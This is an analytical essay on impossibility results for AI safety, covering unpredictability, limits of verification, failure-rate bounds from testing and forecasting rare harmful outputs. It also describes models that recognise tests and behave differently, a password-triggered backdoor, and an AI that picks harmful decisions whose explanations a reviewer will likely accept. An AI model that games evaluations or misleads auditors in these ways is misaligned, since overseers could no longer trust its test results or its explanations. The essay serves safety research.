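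Yampolskiy suggests measuring degrees of unpredictability with "Bayesian surprise", the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what a system does. As a rule of thumb, he estimates that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. He gives no data for this, and it can't be true in general, because a fair coin surprises everyone equally often. But such a measure would be more useful to a safety team than the theorem, since it could show which decisions are hard to foresee.

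### Moves and results

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy uses this example and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the odd balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. As a system gets more capable, an observer who knows its goal becomes less sure of its moves and more sure that it will reach the goal. This state of mind is usually called "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

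Several writers Yampolskiy discusses think that much about the results of advanced AI would be predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would reshape the world according to its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would look like. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude many possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld demonstrated a similar kind of predictability on a small scale with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. For some of these, no shortcut predicts every cell, but they found simpler models that correctly reproduce the large-scale behavior.

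Safety mainly requires predicting a system's results, because the system can stay within the desired states through actions that nobody foresaw. Passengers don't need to know how a pilot will move the controls if they have good reason to expect a safe landing.

Predicting an advanced AI's results is harder than predicting the result of a chess game, where all that matters is who wins. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. An AI that cures a disease through dangerous experiments on people has achieved the predicted result. We therefore need to predict side effects as well as whether the system will reach its goal. Capability also makes results more predictable whether or not they are good for us. Kasparov could have predicted that Deep Blue would try to beat him, but that didn't help him. Bostrom's approach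 also depends on knowing what the system values, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be determined from behavior alone.

People can often rule out a bad action without predicting which good one the system will choose. For example, a chess server that rejects illegal moves prevents even the strongest program from making one. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He would also have to show that at least one of the unpredictable actions could be harmful and that nothing else would prevent it. He adds that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

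### Do these results belong under induction?

Brcic and Yampolskiy classify Yampolskiy's unpredictability theorem inconsistently. They use unpredictability as their example of a limit on induction and put it under induction in their table. In their discussion, however, they list it with unverifiability and uncontrollability among the consequences of limits on deduction and of living in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows.

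The proof works by contradiction and uses no data, but that doesn't settle the question, because the no-free-lunch theorems also have deductive proofs. A better test is probably whether more observations would remove the obstacle. In the earlier example with eight situations, they would, since testers who have tried all eight have nothing left to infer. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on how much the person has observed, so it would apply equally to someone who had watched the system for a century. It doesn't look much like Gödel's or Turing's results either, and mostly follows from what "smarter" means.

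Wolpert's theorems clearly belong under deduction by this test. He proves the basic ones by extending the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars. Unlimited data wouldn't help his devices. Koppl and Rosser's limits are mixed. The failure of Bayesian forecasts to converge is a problem of induction, but the argument about a forecasting program that people can outwit resembles Turing's halting proof, and the conference version of their paper lists "self-reference" and "computability" among its keywords.

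"Induction" seems a reasonable label for Foster and Young's theorem. The players learn from experience, and they succeed if their initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, so the result depends on inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. The theorem is still harder to classify than the others, because an induction problem is supposed to be solvable in the limit, and these players can observe each other forever and still fail to predict each other.

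In its theorem on limited self-awareness, *Impossibility Results in AI* defines an agent as "aware" of a process if the agent observes the process and has a model that predicts it. Brcic and Yampolskiy first argue that no process can be aware of itself. Its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on forever. This would take infinite resources. They then draw an arrow from each process in the agent to any process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. Otherwise, they treat a connected group of processes as one big process. It can't be aware of itself, and nothing outside the group is aware of it, so the agent is unaware of the group as a whole.

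It is plausible that no agent fully monitors itself, but the regress isn't inevitable for every kind of self-knowledge, since a finite program can print its own complete code. The argument also moves quickly from awareness of each part to awareness of the whole, and Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether processes can monitor each other in a circle. The obstacle is finite resources combined with self-reference, so the theorem would fit better under deduction or intractability than under induction. Brcic and Yampolskiy relate it to results on self-comprehension and self-belief, and they discuss the self-belief results under deduction.

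"k-incomprehensibility" comes from a 1998 paper by José Hernández-Orallo that defines intelligence using a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The entry consists only of definitions, which can be useful for stating a theorem but don't make anything impossible, so it has no obstacle to classify.

The entry on unambiguous communication cites a 2021 paper in which William Howe and Yampolskiy argue that natural language can't be perfectly unambiguous. They give examples of ambiguity in sounds, grammar, meaning and context, but their conclusion holds only under simplifying assumptions. If someone tells an AI agent to "delete the old files and backups", they could mean all the backups or only the old ones. Repeating the instruction wouldn't help, because the person would use the same words for either meaning, which makes this a case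 of indistinguishability. The agent could ask which backups the person meant. The reply might be ambiguous in some other way, but it would probably be clear enough to act on.

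## Does the survey show that AI safety cannot be verified, and how has it been received?

Brcic and Yampolskiy draw their main practical conclusion about induction at the very end of the survey. In the journal version of *Impossibility Results in AI*, they argue that as AI systems become more capable and more general, people will use them where failures are dangerous. Engineers in such fields rely more on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. For highly capable AI, they argue, this can't give a 100% guarantee, because deduction has limits and nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. The alternative is rigorous testing, analysis and frequent auditing. This is induction, where the impossibility results are "a lot less strict", but it can't give a 100% guarantee either. On how much testing is enough, they say only that the question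 resembles Pascal's wager.

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies any finite sacrifice. Similarly, if a catastrophe counts as infinitely bad, any test that makes it slightly less likely is worth its cost, so testing never ends. If the loss is finite, testing should eventually stop. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and another round of tests would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That round is worth $10,000, so developers should run it only if it costs less.

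The revised preprint of *Impossibility Results in AI* is more optimistic than the journal version. Its conclusion doesn't mention testing or auditing, and states simply that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". The journal version drops this claim and adds that induction also rules out certainty. The change seems right, since a probabilistic guarantee needs assumptions that the preprint doesn't state.

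### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The claim about formal verification rests largely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given property. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or designing a system so that its safety is easy to check.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what can still be verified. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. A program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can catch every violation by running each program for long enough, but no method can confirm every program that obeys the rule. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one.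 This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

The gatekeeper's job becomes feasible if it may reject some safe programs. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's core, does this by admitting only programs it can prove safe. The rule could also be limited to a fixed number of steps, such as a program's first million. Every case is then decidable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for that many steps.

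Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while watching 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. However, the programs had at most 24 instructions, and the forbidden operation was a precisely defined event, unlike "harm".

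In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, an article on his website, Brcic quotes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. Lipton says that if you have proved that no method of type X can solve a problem, you should look carefully at methods outside X. He complains that impossibility proofs "often are not very careful about X". Here, X is the type of checker that gives the right answer about every program, and a developer who builds only systems that pass a strict checker is working outside X.

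This may greatly reduce capability. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can in principle check a fixed system in a fixed, finite environment, although it may take impossibly long. For systems that rewrite their own code, he shows that under certain conditions on how they do so, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Developers can avoid this result by permitting only a small set of changes, but he points out that they then give up some self-improvement.

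The point about unknown axioms is harder to avoid. A proof can show that a car's software always brakes in time if the tires grip the road as the engineers assume. But people learn from observation whether the tires do grip on a wet road, so a proof about a physical system always depends partly on induction. This is probably the best reason to doubt any 100% guarantee, but it applies to bridges as much as to AI.

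### Three thousand trials without a failure

If a system's true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of it completing 3,000 trials without a failure would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, the bound is three divided by the number of trials.

That bound may be good enough for a system that people use a few times, but over a million uses it still allows about 1,000 failures. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and a system that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses.

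The no-free-lunch theorems don't undermine this calculation, because it bounds the average failure rate and doesn't predict what will happen in any particular untested situation. The bound holds however the system works inside, as long as the trials are independent random draws from the situations in which people will actually use the system.

Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that passes every test at every stage but is never safe. At stage *t*, the tests cover inputs 0 to *t*, and the system behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. When the testers add an input, the system changes so that it passes that one too. He doesn't suggest that this would happen by accident, and the construction works only if the tests are predictable. If the system failed in 1% of real uses, 3,000 randomly chosen uses would almost certainly include a failure.

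### Forecasting rare failures

Some passes on a test are closer to failure than others, and counting passes and failures discards that information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures too rare to show up in a test. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same query, so they estimate the probability *p* that a query produces a harmful response, even if *p* is tiny. They then convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.

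Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, many kinds of data approximately satisfy the following equation when *n* is large:

log(1/*n*) = *a* · *Q*(*n*) + *b*

This is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to much larger *n*.

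They tested this on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query out of 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they give developers false confidence.

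*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related experiment with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, 7,725 in total. Risk estimates for 30% of these reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk. If a share *s* of queries falls below that level, the chance that *n* new queries include at least one above it is 1 − *s*^*n*. If *s* is 99.9% and there are 3,000 new queries, the chance is 95%.

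These encouraging results show that a test can provide much more information than a pass rate. But the extrapolation relies on the inductive bias that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the less rare ones. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password would break that pattern, and the ten highest scores would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases, and they assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

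### Systems that recognize a test

An AI system may be able to detect when it is being tested. If it behaves differently in tests, the bound from 3,000 clean trials can be badly wrong. For example, a system might fail in 1% of real uses, detect 98% of tests, and never fail in those. It would fail in only 0.02% of trials, so it would have a 55% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. In a million real uses, it would fail about 10,000 times, ten times as often as the bound allows.

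Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He cites earlier work in which models changed their behavior in response to signs of an evaluation. He calls a model "evaluation-aware" if its behavior depends on a signal correlated with being tested. An aligned model and one that complies only during tests can then produce the same distribution of test results, and if they do, no analysis of those results can tell them apart. To show that such models exist, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation. It always complied when the signal was explicit, but not always when the prompt only implied an evaluation.

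In Brcic and Yampolskiy's terms, this is a case of indistinguishability, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. If testers could remove every clue that distinguishes a test from real use, they would face only the ordinary problem of induction, where more trials lower the bound. Santos-Grueiro still considers testing useful for finding failures and measuring behavior under known conditions, and he suggests adding evidence from inside the model.

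### Can an auditor rely on explanations?

An auditor might also ask the system why it made a decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy's theorem on the "unfairness of explainability" concerns this kind of check. In the theorem, a decision-maker produces a decision *D*, an explainer produces an explanation *A*, and a verifier reads *A* and returns a verdict *C*, which can block the decision. The decision-maker is dishonest and benefits when the verifier accepts a harmful decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this benefit the "malignant gain", *f*(*D*, *C*).

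In one version, the same system decides and explains, so it can choose the pair of decision and explanation with the largest expected gain. In the other, the explainer is separate, so the decision-maker controls only *D* and has to predict how the explainer will describe it and how the verifier will react.

The theorem has two parts:

1. Without the full record of the computation that led to the decision, or something equivalent, the verifier can't tell which of the consistent explanations is true.
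2. The malignant gain increases as the decision-maker gets better models of *f*, the explainer and the verifier.

In the proof sketch, the verifier can't follow the full computation, so it needs an explanation. Any useful explanation is therefore a simplification, and many simplifications fit the same decision, including some that make a harmful decision look harmless. A decision-maker that knew nothing about the other two roles or its own payoffs couldn't exploit this, because by the no-free-lunch theorems all its strategies would do about equally well on average. But people build such systems to solve particular problems and to give explanations that suit particular users, which gives the systems the knowledge they need to mislead them.

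Suppose an AI that buys supplies for a hospital could make either of two harmful purchases. The first is worth 10 to the AI, and the reviewer would accept the AI's explanation 20% of the time, so the expected gain is 2. The second is worth 4, and the reviewer would accept the explanation 90% of the time, so the expected gain is 3.6. An AI that knows nothing about the reviewer might choose the first, while one with a good model of the reviewer would choose the second.

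The first part of the theorem, which is really about indistinguishability, is plausible, but it assumes that the verifier has very little evidence. Explanations that fit one decision often predict different choices in other cases, so a reviewer can test them. If the AI says it chose a supplier for its low price, the reviewer can raise that price in a simulation and see whether the choice changes. Such experiments can rule out many false explanations, unless the AI recognizes them as tests.

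"Increases" is too strong in the second part, because better information doesn't help a decision-maker that has already found its best option, or one whose verifier rejects everything. With a fixed explainer and verifier, an ideal decision-maker can't do worse on average by knowing more, because it can ignore what it learns. But a verifier that realizes the system has studied it may switch to random in-depth audits, which could reduce the gain. The theorem does support keeping the explainer separate from the system it explains.

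Brcic and Yampolskiy also conjecture that the simpler an explanation is compared with the real process, the more harmful decisions it can excuse. They leave the size of this gap, and how to reduce it, to future research.

### Conditional guarantees and an "undo"

Since neither proof nor testing gives certainty, Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend building limitations into systems so that simpler guarantees hold under stated conditions. They borrow the idea from control theory, where an engineer might show that a machine returns to a stable state after any disturbance below a certain size. The journal version adds this proposal to the conclusion, along with the suggestion that a series of increasingly capable AI systems could help extend the guarantees. Brcic and Yampolskiy expect AI policy to balance the pursuit of capability against how much of this conditional control can be achieved.

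This approach seems sensible, and it fits well with the gatekeeper that admits only programs it can check. However, the guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that its conditions will hold. If it covers disturbances up to a certain size, someone still has to estimate how often larger ones occur, and the calculation with 3,000 trials applies again.

Both versions also recommend keeping people involved. Human preferences change, so a system that stops taking human input could drift away from what people want. Brcic and Yampolskiy propose that the system offer a set of options, none of which is better than another on every criterion, and let a person choose. They agree with Yampolskiy's earlier work that people also need a way to "undo" the result. By their own definition, though, a catastrophic outcome is a state from which the desired states can no longer be reached. Undoing can therefore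 fix other mistakes but not a catastrophe, so someone has to recognize irreversible actions before the system takes them.

### How others have used the survey

The Effective Altruism Forum page *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show* contains the essay "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?", which borrows the survey's definitions of a system and control. Under the survey's definition, system A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve the states that A desires. The essay argues that any method of aligning an AI must work as a control loop, in which the AI senses the effects of its actions, compares them with its values and corrects its errors. It claims that the AI can track only a tiny fraction of those effects, and concludes that a self-sustaining general AI would necessarily cause human extinction.

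That is a much stronger conclusion than Brcic and Yampolskiy's, who write that "there is hope for practicality". The definition of control doesn't support that conclusion either, since it doesn't specify how many side effects a system must track to reach the states it desires. One commenter on the page objected that an aligned AI would notice the danger and act to prevent it. The essay's author replied that the objection assumes a degree of control that the essay argues is impossible.

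The two academic citations are brief. Gumbau Mezquita credits Brcic and Yampolskiy with noting that many impossibility proofs share a "diagonal" construction, which builds an object that differs from every entry on a list. Brcic and Yampolskiy make this point about deduction, but Gumbau Mezquita cites it after a theorem in which a verifier inspects finitely many inputs and the system misbehaves on the rest. That theorem is closer to what Brcic and Yampolskiy call induction.

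Pérez-Acle cites the survey once, as background, noting that such results "have been surveyed". He distinguishes his own subject, where the gatekeeper can read the code but can't compute the answer, from Santos-Grueiro's, where the tests don't contain the answer. This is close to the survey's distinction between deduction and the categories that deal with data, but he doesn't use its labels. Neither he nor Gumbau Mezquita nor the forum essay discusses the induction category itself.
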